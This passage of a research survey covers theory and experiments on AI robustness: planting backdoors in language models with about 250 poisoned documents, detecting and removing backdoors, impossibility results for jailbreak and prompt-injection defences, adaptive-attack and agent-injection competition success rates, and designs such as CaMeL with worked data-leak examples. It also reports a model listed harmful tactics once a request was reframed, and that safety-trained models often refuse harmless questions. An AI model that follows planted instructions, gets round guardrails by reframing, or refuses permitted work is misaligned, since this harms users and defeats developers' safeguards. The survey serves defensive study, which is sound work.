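In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned text is needed to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

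This is consistent with the theorems on average error, because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so a model can respond to the trigger in any way without a noticeable change in its average error. Certificates for individual answers cover such inputs, but they are hard to obtain at this scale. With partition-and-vote, even a unanimous answer is certified against 250 added documents only if more than 500 models vote, each trained on less than 0.2% of the text.

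### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient method can detect. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through poisoned data can be detected efficiently, because an efficient defender could also learn any trigger that training can learn from examples. A supplier who controls the whole training process is not limited to triggers that can be learned from examples.

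Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They assume that the supplied model is accurate on average, which the user can check on test data, but that it may be wrong on any inputs the attacker chose. The user works out the answer for a given input from the model's answers to other, randomly chosen inputs.

For example, suppose the correct label of a string of bits is "even" or "odd" according to the number of 1s in certain unknown positions, and the supplied model is right on 95% of all strings but wrong on the string x. The user draws a random string r and makes a second string by flipping the bits of x wherever r has a 1. The correct label of x is "even" if the correct labels of r and the second string match and "odd" if they differ. Each of these two strings, taken alone, is uniformly random, so the model has only a 5% chance of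 being wrong on it, wherever the attacker placed the errors. The chance that either of the model's two labels is wrong is therefore at most 10%. If the user repeats this with 25 random strings and takes the majority answer, the chance of a wrong result is less than one in a million.

Randomized smoothing would not help here because it evaluates the model only on inputs close to x. The attacker can corrupt the model's outputs on all of those inputs without noticeably lowering its average accuracy.

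The method needs a known relationship between the correct labels of different inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it works when numerical labels are close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial of the input. In these cases, it cleans the model's answer to one input at a time. Another version produces a whole clean model and works when the labels are close to a combination of a few parities, which includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few bits. In each case, the cleaned answers are nearly the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, and they are accurate on average, though individual answers can be wrong.

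They also proved that no such method can work for every data distribution. A method is useful only if it takes less work than training a new model. For parity, the saving can be large, because learning the rule from random examples with some wrong labels is the learning parity with noise problem described earlier. But nobody knows of a comparable relationship between the labels of different photographs. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

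### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. They defined a game:

1. The attacker chooses a data distribution and an original classifier from a known family.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second classifier from the family that gives the trigger a different label but disagrees with the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
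4. The defender receives either the original classifier with a random input or the altered classifier with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can fully inspect the classifier and draw more inputs from the distribution. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases symmetrical, and the defender could not tell which classifier was the original.

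With unlimited computing time, the best defender fails with a probability proportional to dε, up to the 50% failure rate of random guessing, where d is the family's VC dimension. Defence is therefore reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d. If ε is about 1/d, the attacker can pick d inputs that the family can label in every possible way and change the label of one, and the defender can't detect the change from the other labels.

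The defender predicts what the original classifier would have answered. Suppose d is 10 and ε is one in 100,000. The defender draws 10,000 random inputs, labels them with the received classifier, and uses a standard learning method to predict the label of the suspicious input. About 10% of the time, the altered classifier disagrees with the original on at least one of the random inputs. Otherwise, the prediction is wrong with an average probability of at most d/10,000, or 0.1%. The defender repeats this many times with fresh inputs and raises the alarm if most predictions differ from the classifier's actual answer. The 10% of predictions that used altered labels are too few to form a majority. The vote fails only if the learning method also mispredicts the suspicious input at least 40% of the time, which can be true of at most 0.25% of triggers.

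This strategy is efficient whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the family. Some families can be defended efficiently even though no efficient algorithm can learn them. Christiano and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the family of all programs of moderate size.

Decision trees on uniformly random bits are a natural case where defence is faster than learning. A decision tree checks bits one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^(−40). If the original tree reaches its leaf for the trigger after i checks and the altered tree after j, the two trees disagree on every input that passes the same checks. These inputs make up at least a share 2^(−i−j) of all inputs. That share can be at most ε, so i + j must be at least 40. But the probability that a random input needs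 20 or more checks in a tree of this size is at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%. The original tree therefore almost always needs fewer than 20 checks for the trigger, in which case the altered tree needs more than 20. The defender can run the tree once and raise the alarm if it makes 20 or more checks.

The two theories of backdoor defence differ in what the attacker controls and what the defender must achieve. In Christiano and colleagues' theory, the attacker chooses the correct rule but not the trigger, and the defender must recover the original answer exactly. In Goldwasser and colleagues' theory, the attacker chooses the trigger instead of the rule, and the defender only needs an answer that doesn't depend on the tampering.

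### Sanitizing a classifier from an untrusted supplier

Some backdoors respond to a tiny change that the attacker can make to almost any input. A classifier with such a backdoor has a large boundary volume, so a method that reduces it also limits the backdoor. In testable sanitization, announced in 2026 and described in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, the user receives a classifier with a claim that its boundary volume is small. An efficient algorithm queries the classifier and examines samples of the data, then either rejects the classifier or produces a similar one with small boundary volume. The algorithm must not reject the classifier if the claim is true.

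The method works for every data distribution, but in n dimensions the distance it protects is about √n times smaller than the distance claimed. For images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, a claimed distance of 0.28 shrinks to about 0.01. No method that works for every distribution can reduce this loss by more than logarithmic factors.

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* gives a learning algorithm that, for Gaussian inputs, can replace an untrusted classifier with a robust one. The user labels fresh random inputs with the untrusted classifier and trains the replacement on them. The replacement has a small boundary volume at the full distance even if the supplier lied, and it approximately preserves the original's answers if the original was close to a robust classifier. Training takes the same impractical amount of computation as learning from ordinary examples. Neither guarantee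 covers a trigger that changes the input by more than the protected distance, such as a sticker on a road sign.

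## What limits apply to language models that read untrusted text?

Most of the theory for images starts from a perturbation set, such as all changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Researchers have no agreed equivalent for text, where replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewriting every word may preserve it. Someone who writes to a chatbot can also submit anything that fits in the context window, the amount of text the model can read at once, without starting from an existing input. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably.

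Whether an answer is harmful depends on its meaning and on who reads it. Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a question about how people break banks' encryption. A historian, a student of cryptography or a thief might ask it, and the text alone may not show which of them did.

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other text that the model reads while working for someone else. Since 2023, several papers have proved that defences against these attacks must fail in some way. The proofs rest on widely differing premises, and some of the theorems are much weaker than their summaries suggest.

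### Harmful tendencies that a prompt can amplify

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, a badly behaved one with a small weight α and a well-behaved one with the remaining weight. As the model reads a prompt, the weights shift by Bayes' rule toward the source more likely to have produced that prompt.

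Suppose α is e^(−20), or about one in 485 million, and the bad source is about 148 times (e^5) as likely as the good one to produce a sentence typical of the bad source. After four such sentences, the two sources have about equal weight. After six, the bad source has about 22,000 times the weight of the good one, and the model continues the text almost exactly as the bad source would.

In general, let β be the average gain per sentence in the logarithm of these odds, which is 5 in the example. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good) and assume that the bad source's average score is at most γ, a negative number, after every prompt. They prove that some prompt of

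(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β sentences

brings the model's average score below γ + ε. With ε = 0.01, the example requires about five sentences. Safety training that squared α, reducing it to about one in 2 × 10^17, would add only four more.

Two common precautions also do no more than lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the developer puts fixed instructions before the user's text, the required length grows roughly in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the system generates 1,000 answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs an extra ln(1,000)/β sentences, or about 1.4 in the example.

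In an experiment with the chat version of Llama 2, the formula predicted a shift after about three sentences, which was close to the observed result. The experiment covered two mild behaviours, disagreeableness and anti-immigration views, and used a separately trained copy of the model to represent the bad source. The chat model's β was about five times that of the model before safety training. Wolf and colleagues therefore suggest that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with a prompt.

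*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* summarises its theorem as showing that prompts can trigger any behaviour that a model shows with positive probability. Standard language models give every string some probability, so this would include every behaviour. But the proof also assumes that the model has a persistent harmful tendency, with a fixed weight α, and that it treats the prompt as evidence for that tendency. Suppose a model produces a harmful sentence with a probability of one in a billion, whatever text came before. No prompt can raise that probability. The theorem doesn't apply, because a tendency with a fixed weight α would make long runs of harmful sentences far more common than they are in this model.

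Ordinary tests reveal little about whether this premise holds. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that a refusal shows only that one sampled answer was safe. Two models that both refuse a request may still differ greatly in the total probability they give to harmful answers.

### An argument from Gödel's theorem

Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It starts from the fact that any policy that forbids one prompt forbids infinitely many, since adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt gives another forbidden prompt.

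The statement "every program that outputs x is longer than a million bits" is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts x, because only finitely many programs have a million bits or fewer. Suppose a reliable proof checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that x. Writing the number one million takes 20 bits, and the rest of the program might take 10,000. A program of about 10,020 bits would therefore output x, which contradicts the statement. So there are true statements about forbidden prompts that the checker can never verify.

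Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow, because the unprovable statements concern the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. For example, the theorem applies to a policy that forbids every prompt containing a certain word, yet a one-line filter enforces that policy perfectly. The proof also uses a program that goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which requires a procedure that can already identify them.

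Vassilev's separate version for finite context windows has the same gap. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false, so we can't infer anything about guardrails from a checker's failure to prove it.

The conclusion may still be true for policies that depend on meaning. Vassilev also argues for it informally, on the grounds that people can express a harmful request in endlessly many ways while a guardrail has finitely many rules. That argument is plausible, but the theorem doesn't make it rigorous.

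### Rewriting prompts before the model reads them

Some defences place a wrapper around the model that rewrites dangerous prompts and passes on the rest. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved that such a wrapper can't have all three of these properties:

- continuity, meaning that similar prompts lead to similar rewrites
- preservation of usefulness, meaning that safe prompts pass through unchanged
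- completeness, meaning that every prompt, once rewritten, has a harm score strictly below a chosen threshold

They checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean, so any doubt concerns the premises.

Suppose prompts form a line from 0 to 1, each prompt's position is its harm score, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper must leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged, including those at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, and that prompt is not strictly below the threshold. The general proof extends this argument to any space of prompts without gaps.

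This failure can be very small. For example, suppose a wrapper replaces every prompt x above 0.5 with 1 − x, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 0.9 becomes 0.1. The wrapper is continuous and preserves usefulness, and only the borderline prompt at exactly 0.5 fails to become strictly safe. If the model responds harmlessly to that prompt, such as with a polite refusal, the failure does no damage.

Bhatt and colleagues also proved that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe if a further condition holds, namely that the harm score near the borderline prompt rises in some direction at a rate above ℓ(K + 1). K is the wrapper's Lipschitz constant, and ℓ is the most the harm score changes per unit of distance that the wrapper moves a prompt. In the example, the score rises at a rate of 1 while ℓ(K + 1) is 2, so the condition fails. The condition can hold when the wrapper moves prompts in directions that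 hardly reduce the harm score.

One test of the theorem used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, with prompts arranged on a grid by how indirect they were and how much authority they claimed. Of the 82 grid cells with data, 66 were unsafe. One continuous wrapper moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which harm fell fastest. The theorem predicted that at least three particular cells would stay unsafe, and they did. A wrapper that could jump up to eight grid steps to a safe cell left no unsafe cells, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't continuous.

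Continuity is a questionable requirement for text. Strings are discrete, so no sequence of ever smaller edits leads from a safe prompt to a borderline one. A filter that accepts one prompt and refuses a very similar one makes the kind of jump that the theorem excludes.

Bhatt and colleagues therefore proved a version for finite sets of prompts. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every prompt safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A wrapper that replaces every dangerous prompt with "Hello" does this without affecting any safe prompt. Later stages then can't detect the attack, so any attack log has to record the original prompt. The theorems don't cover safety training, filters on the model's output or human review.

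### Policies that no program can enforce exactly

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a limit on output filters in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. For a model that can output any string, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some program can decide, for each string, whether the policy forbids it. A policy that is just a list of banned phrases meets this condition.

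No filter can correctly decide, for every program a language model might output, whether the program would delete a user's files. For any calculation, the model could output a program that performs the calculation and then deletes the files. This program is harmful only if the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine whether this will happen for every calculation.

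Every filter for such a policy misjudges infinitely many outputs, and a filter that stops everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. However, the theorem sets no lower limit on the average error. The misjudged outputs could have a total probability of one in a trillion, and users might then never see one. Real outputs also have a maximum length, so a finite list could in principle record the correct decision for every output.

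Such a list would be too long to use, and other exact methods can be slow. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that decides whether an AI agent's program may run. Watching a program run is enough to confirm a violation, but no system of checkable proofs can clear every safe program. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and misbehave only if it finds one. That program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

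If the policy covers only a program's first T steps, a gatekeeper can always reach the right verdict, but for some programs doing so takes almost as much work as running all T steps. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that such hard cases were not typical. But an attacker can write hard cases on purpose, so random programs are a poor guide to what an attacker would write. Amer and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Ball and colleagues that, under cryptographic assumptions, there can be no efficient filter even when a perfect one exists.

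All these arguments assume that the checker must handle any program or output it receives. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no program can decide for every AI system whether it is aligned, which they define as all its outputs meeting a given standard. But they argue that developers can choose which systems to build, and that a system is safe by construction if developers start with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety.

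The system must also be guaranteed to stop. A single run of a neural network always stops because it performs a fixed number of operations. An agent that calls the network repeatedly might not, so Melo and colleagues propose a step limit. Testing a finished system on every possible input is still impractical, since a 1,000-bit input has 2^1000 possible values. They instead propose that a judge program check each output as it is produced and replace any it rejects with a fixed safe output.

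Undecidability therefore doesn't rule out a system that its developers designed to be checkable. The hard part is writing the judge. A few lines of code are enough to judge the rule "never email an address outside the company", but nobody knows how to write an exact judge for "never help anyone plan a crime".

Checking actions instead of text avoids part of this problem. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on named actions if it sees each action before it happens and can stop it. For example, the monitor can block a deletion command when a program issues it, so it doesn't have to predict whether the program will delete files. Designs that separate instructions from untrusted data also rely on controls outside the model.

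### Advice that helps both sides

The same answer can serve good and bad purposes, which is a problem even for a perfect judge of texts. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they said instead that a coworker might try this on them and that they wanted to be prepared, the model listed some. Someone who does want to make a coworker unhappy can therefore get the list by using the second wording.

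To find out whether cleverer advice could avoid this, they modelled an attacker and a defender in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. For example, a guard can protect only one of two buildings, whose contents are worth 3 and 1, and a thief can enter only one. The guard's best plan is to protect the first building 75% of the time, which makes the expected loss 0.75 whichever building the thief chooses. The thief's best plan is to enter the first building 25% of the time.

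With only two buildings, both plans are easy to calculate. In large games, finding either plan from scratch can be hard, but anyone who knows one side's plan can usually derive the other's by solving linear equations. Mattsson and colleagues proved that three conditions therefore can't all hold:

1. In every game, the AI tells the defender enough to find the best defence.
2. In at least one game, the attacker doesn't learn enough to find the best attack.
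3. Both sides can read the same advice.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve linear equations and anything else the defender can solve. Any two of the conditions are compatible, provided the attacker can't find the best attack in every game without help. The AI could advise the defender privately, advise everyone, or advise no one.

In this theorem, harm means that the attacker learns the best attack, not that the defender loses more. The guard's expected loss stays at 0.75 whatever the thief knows. The thief's knowledge only removes the guard's chance to benefit from the thief's mistakes. For example, if the thief chose a building at random and the guard knew this, the guard could always stay at the first building and lose only 0.5 on average.

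Sometimes public advice is useless to the defender. In another of their games, two players look for a treasure hidden in one of two places, and they share it if both choose the right one. If only the defender knows the place, the defender gets 3/4 of the treasure on average. If both players know, each gets 1/2, the same as without any advice.

Selective advice can do better. In a third game there are four equally likely situations, two in which knowing the situation lets the defender win and two in which it lets the attacker win. An AI that reveals the situation only in the first two raises the defender's average payoff from 1/2 to 3/4, while revealing it in all four leaves the payoff at 1/2. The severity of the trade-off therefore depends on whether some information is useful mainly for defence, and the general theorem doesn't show how often real requests involve such information.

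Otherwise, the AI must learn more about who is asking. Mattsson and colleagues suggest vetting users or asking follow-up questions that a genuine defender could answer easily, though attackers can lie or behave well until they get what they want. *Robust Critics* (2026) argues that a single message can't reveal a user's intent, since a curious person may ask a question that looks dangerous, and an attacker may start with an innocent one. It also reports that further safety training tends to worsen the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, and that safety-trained models often refuse harmless questions that resemble attacks. Because a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless, *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measures safety and usefulness separately.

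### How often attacks succeed

None of these theorems shows how hard it is to find a successful attack. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two prompt injection defences, as few as 1% of a fixed set of known attacks succeeded, compared with more than 95% of adaptive attacks. Participants in a contest of over 500 people succeeded in every scenario tested, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

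Athalye and colleagues found the same pattern with image classifiers in 2018. The main difference is that simple gradient methods break image defences with little computation, whereas automated attacks on text are slow and often less effective than attacks by skilled people. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known method makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce one short piece of attack text. They gave their attackers a large amount of computation to test whether each defence could be broken at all, regardless of the computation required.

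*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models from several leading developers. The models worked as agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. An attack usually counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

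Participants succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts, or about once in every 31. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 8 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success against the weakest model, and about 140 against the strongest. That difference matters if each attempt costs money or risks detection, but much less if the attacker can send thousands of emails. Participants kept succeeding against every model at a roughly steady rate during the competition, so they did not seem to be running out of attacks.

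These rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text, which real attackers usually can't, but they had only one turn to influence the model. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning. All of them date from 2025, so current models may have very different rates. The organisers have repeated the competition with newer models, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

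Defences can also force attackers to use more computation without stopping them. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computation an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. On a set of 100 harmful requests, safety training by reinforcement learning raised this amount unevenly, and helped most with requests for disinformation and expert advice. Later training can undo earlier gains. Two standard attacks could not reach a 50% success rate within the computation budget against an early version of the open model Tulu 3, but two later versions were less robust.

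### NIST's advice to keep searching

In June 2026, NIST used Vassilev's theorem to argue that developers cannot finish securing a model before release. Vassilev recommends that red teams constantly search for new adversarial prompts, that developers keep updating guardrails against the prompts the red teams find, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

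This advice doesn't depend on the theorem. Published defences have failed repeatedly, which is reason enough to keep testing, and a guardrail that blocks known attacks at least forces attackers to find new ones.

The competition suggests that attacks are still cheap. Its prizes totalled $40,000, less than $5 for each successful attack, although many participants probably also took part for interest or reputation. If new attacks remain this cheap, guardrail updates will protect models only briefly, and safety will depend mainly on limiting what a compromised model can do.

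## How can the theory guide the design of high-stakes systems?

Engineers can restrict what a model is able to do even if nobody can make it robust to hostile text. They may also be able to check every case if the model has only a few inputs. Researchers have built systems using each approach, and their results show what such guarantees cover and what drawbacks they have.

### Separating instructions from untrusted data

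The safest way to protect a model that makes decisions is to keep it from reading any untrusted text. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti et al. (2025), does this by dividing the work between two language models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes and tests this design.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email Anna the total of this month's invoices, and one invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

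1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that fetches the invoices, extracts the amounts, adds them up and emails the total to Anna.
2. An ordinary interpreter, which is not a learned model, runs the program.
3. When the program needs an amount, a "quarantined" model reads the invoice and returns a value. This model can't use any tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source, and any value computed from others inherits their labels.
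5. Before each sensitive action, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy and blocks the action if the policy forbids it.

The hidden instruction may fool the quarantined model, but the worst that model can do is return a wrong amount. No step of the program reads passwords or writes to a stranger.

The separation isn't enough when the plan depends on untrusted data. If the user asks the assistant to pay a bill described in a file, an attacker can put a different account number in the file. A policy can block payments to any account number that comes from a file, but this also blocks payment of genuine bills.

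Garby and colleagues measured both effects on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection. There are 16 banking tasks with nine attacks on each, or 144 combinations. In 97 of them, the attack needs an action that the plan would not normally contain, so separating the two models is generally enough. In the other 47, the plan already contains everything the attacker needs. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the completed runs but finished only 18 of 48 attempts, about half as many as without the checks.

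Without the checks, a few attacks succeeded. In two of them, the assistant's task was to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that would carry out any instruction in the file, which gave the attacker control of the tools again.

### Closing the leaks

This kind of guarantee holds only if the labels follow the data everywhere, and Garby and colleagues found two places where CaMeL's labels don't. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich", changes it to "poor" if the account balance is below some threshold, and emails an attacker if the variable is still "rich". CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program makes the change. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the variable still counts as public and CaMeL allows the email.

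The second leak is in the code that restarts a program after a failure, which CaMeL doesn't track. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question. Twenty answers are enough to find a balance of up to a million dollars to the nearest dollar.

Garby and colleagues designed a programming language that labels every value at every step, and proved its security in the proof assistant Lean. The proof covers the interpreter that calls the language model, and holds for every program the model might write. Changing secret data can't alter the probability of anything an outsider sees, except through whether the program finishes. A program can mark untrusted data as trusted only with an explicit command, which a reviewer can find. If a program never uses this command, even a fully compromised model can't violate the policy,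 provided that the developer has labelled the data sources correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool. The proof doesn't depend on the model's robustness, so the limits on robust learning don't weaken it.

Their agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the task was to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Forbidding the command blocks this attack but also makes the task impossible, because no label can distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one in the same file.

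Other designs from 2026 have similar drawbacks. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard resisted all 105 attacks on a set of workplace-chat tasks, but that its policies reduced completed tasks from 15 of 21 to 8. *SPA* (2026) extends the approach to assistants that store data between requests, where text planted during one request might influence a later one. Its labels stay attached to stored data, and it makes a complete plan before any tool runs. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes more permissive designs, which let an agent process untrusted data and block only certain dangerous uses of it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a September review, calls isolation effective but notes that agents then have more difficulty combining information from different sources.

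### Planning for models that stay exploitable

Some of the researchers who defeated the Go program KataGo argue that developers should also assume that models are exploitable when they use one to train or check another. Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. This training favours answers that the reward model rates too highly, much as an attacker would. In Go, an attacker that started from random play was already beating the undefended KataGo decisively after 0.3% as much training as KataGo had received.

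On this argument, the danger is greatest when the exploitable model supplies the training signal, and smaller for a tool that only inspects the finished model. But if developers respond to each failed inspection by adjusting the training and trying again, they may eventually get a model that the tool wrongly passes. The recommended safeguards are therefore to isolate the models from each other, use several different kinds of check, and limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour.

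One reply is that the reward model only needs to be accurate on the current model's answers. If people keep rating those answers, they will see the ones that exploit it and can correct the reward model. Poor robustness then just increases the number of ratings needed, and larger models have tended to need fewer. The researchers answer that the increase could be exponential, and that adversarial training has not removed such weaknesses elsewhere. The Go experiments partly support the researchers, because new attackers kept finding variations after each round of correction. But those attackers trained until they won, whereas developers can stop training a language model early. The reply also assumes that people can recognise bad answers.

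A lasting weakness may be tolerable if it can't cause serious harm. A self-driving car that circles the block whenever it sees certain stickers is a nuisance, but much less dangerous than one that crashes. Developers can therefore concentrate on ruling out the worst outcomes.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

In an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the model's advice is itself the safety-critical output, so restricting the model's access to tools doesn't help. But such a system has few inputs. ACAS Xu, designed for unmanned aircraft, advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports no conflict. The original design looks up its advice in tables of more than 2 gigabytes, which are too large for older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a replacement made of 45 neural networks that together take up about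 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds.

Katz and colleagues developed their verification program for these networks, and *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) checks ten desired properties from that earlier work. One typical property is that the network orders a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each property concerns a single answer from the network, so verifying it doesn't show that the two aircraft will miss each other, which also depends on how both move and on what the system advises a second later.

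In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the aircraft stay apart. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. They also rounded the positions, angles and speeds before passing them to the networks. The rounding leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the networks on each one. The method works for a network of any size or design.

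They started from every possible near-collision, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. For each, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and kept only the positions in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until no earlier positions remained or the aircraft were more than 10 nautical miles apart, where the system is inactive. In the second case, they had found a path from a safe start to a near-collision.

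The search usually found such a path within a minute, and the original networks, without the rounding, also failed on it. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the way of a faster one behind it when the system turned it back into the faster aircraft's path.

Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system was safe when the aircraft using it flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a case in which the original networks led to a near-collision.

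The proof covers only networks with the rounding step, so an aircraft's networks would need to include that step. It also checks the distance only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on can close by up to 2,400 feet in that time, so they could pass within 500 feet of each other between checks. Bak and Tran say their method could be extended to cover the whole interval. Complete proofs exist for simpler designs. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified two public systems modelled on early versions of the real ones.

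### Adding a safe fallback

An aircraft could use the networks only at speeds where they have been proved safe and switch to another method otherwise. Speed is easy to measure, so the switch could be simple. The original tables are one possible fallback, but they would need their own safety proof. Giving no advice by default would be unsafe, because two aircraft on a collision course will collide if neither turns.

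For software assistants, the usual fallback is to ask the user. TypeGuard suggests this for actions that its policy would block. Asking helps only if the user can recognise a forged bill, and people who have to approve many harmless actions may stop reading the requests.

Another option is to add a second component, so that the system fails only if both components fail at once. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calculates that if each component fails once in a thousand cases and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. A camera and a radar are more likely to fail independently than two neural networks that process the same image, because adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

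### Why testing is not enough

Some safety-critical systems have to fail less than once in a billion hours, a requirement that Littlewood and Strigini (2011) discuss in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. If a system fails at an average rate of r per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

exp(−rT).

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate r is below one in a billion per hour, a test must be long enough that a system with exactly that rate would pass at most 5% of the time. This requires rT to be about 3, where T is the total hours of testing, so the system must run for about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces this to 34 years. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

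Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical tests can't establish the reliability that life-critical systems need for any software. Running several separately written programs doesn't avoid the problem, because the benefit depends on the programs failing independently, and measuring how often they fail together would again take an impossibly long test.

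The calculation also assumes that the system doesn't change and that the test conditions match those in use. An attacker changes the conditions on purpose, but they can also change without an attacker. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

Random tests can also miss whole groups of failures. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations of encounters between aircraft with converging altitudes. They found only about seven near-collisions, all with the system's own aircraft flying slower than 345 feet per second. Their backward search found a near-collision with that aircraft flying at 964 feet per second.

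Guarantees from learning theory also require a very large number of examples when the allowed failure rate is this low. A system that makes one decision per second makes 3,600 in an hour, so to fail at most once in a billion hours, it can make errors in only about 3 of every 10 trillion decisions. For a VC dimension of 10, the best general guarantees for robust learning would require about 36 trillion examples, even if the unknown constant in those guarantees is 1.

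Engineers therefore need other evidence. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends a dependability case, a written argument, supported partly by test results, that the required properties follow from the system's design and from stated assumptions about its surroundings.

### Guaranteed safe AI

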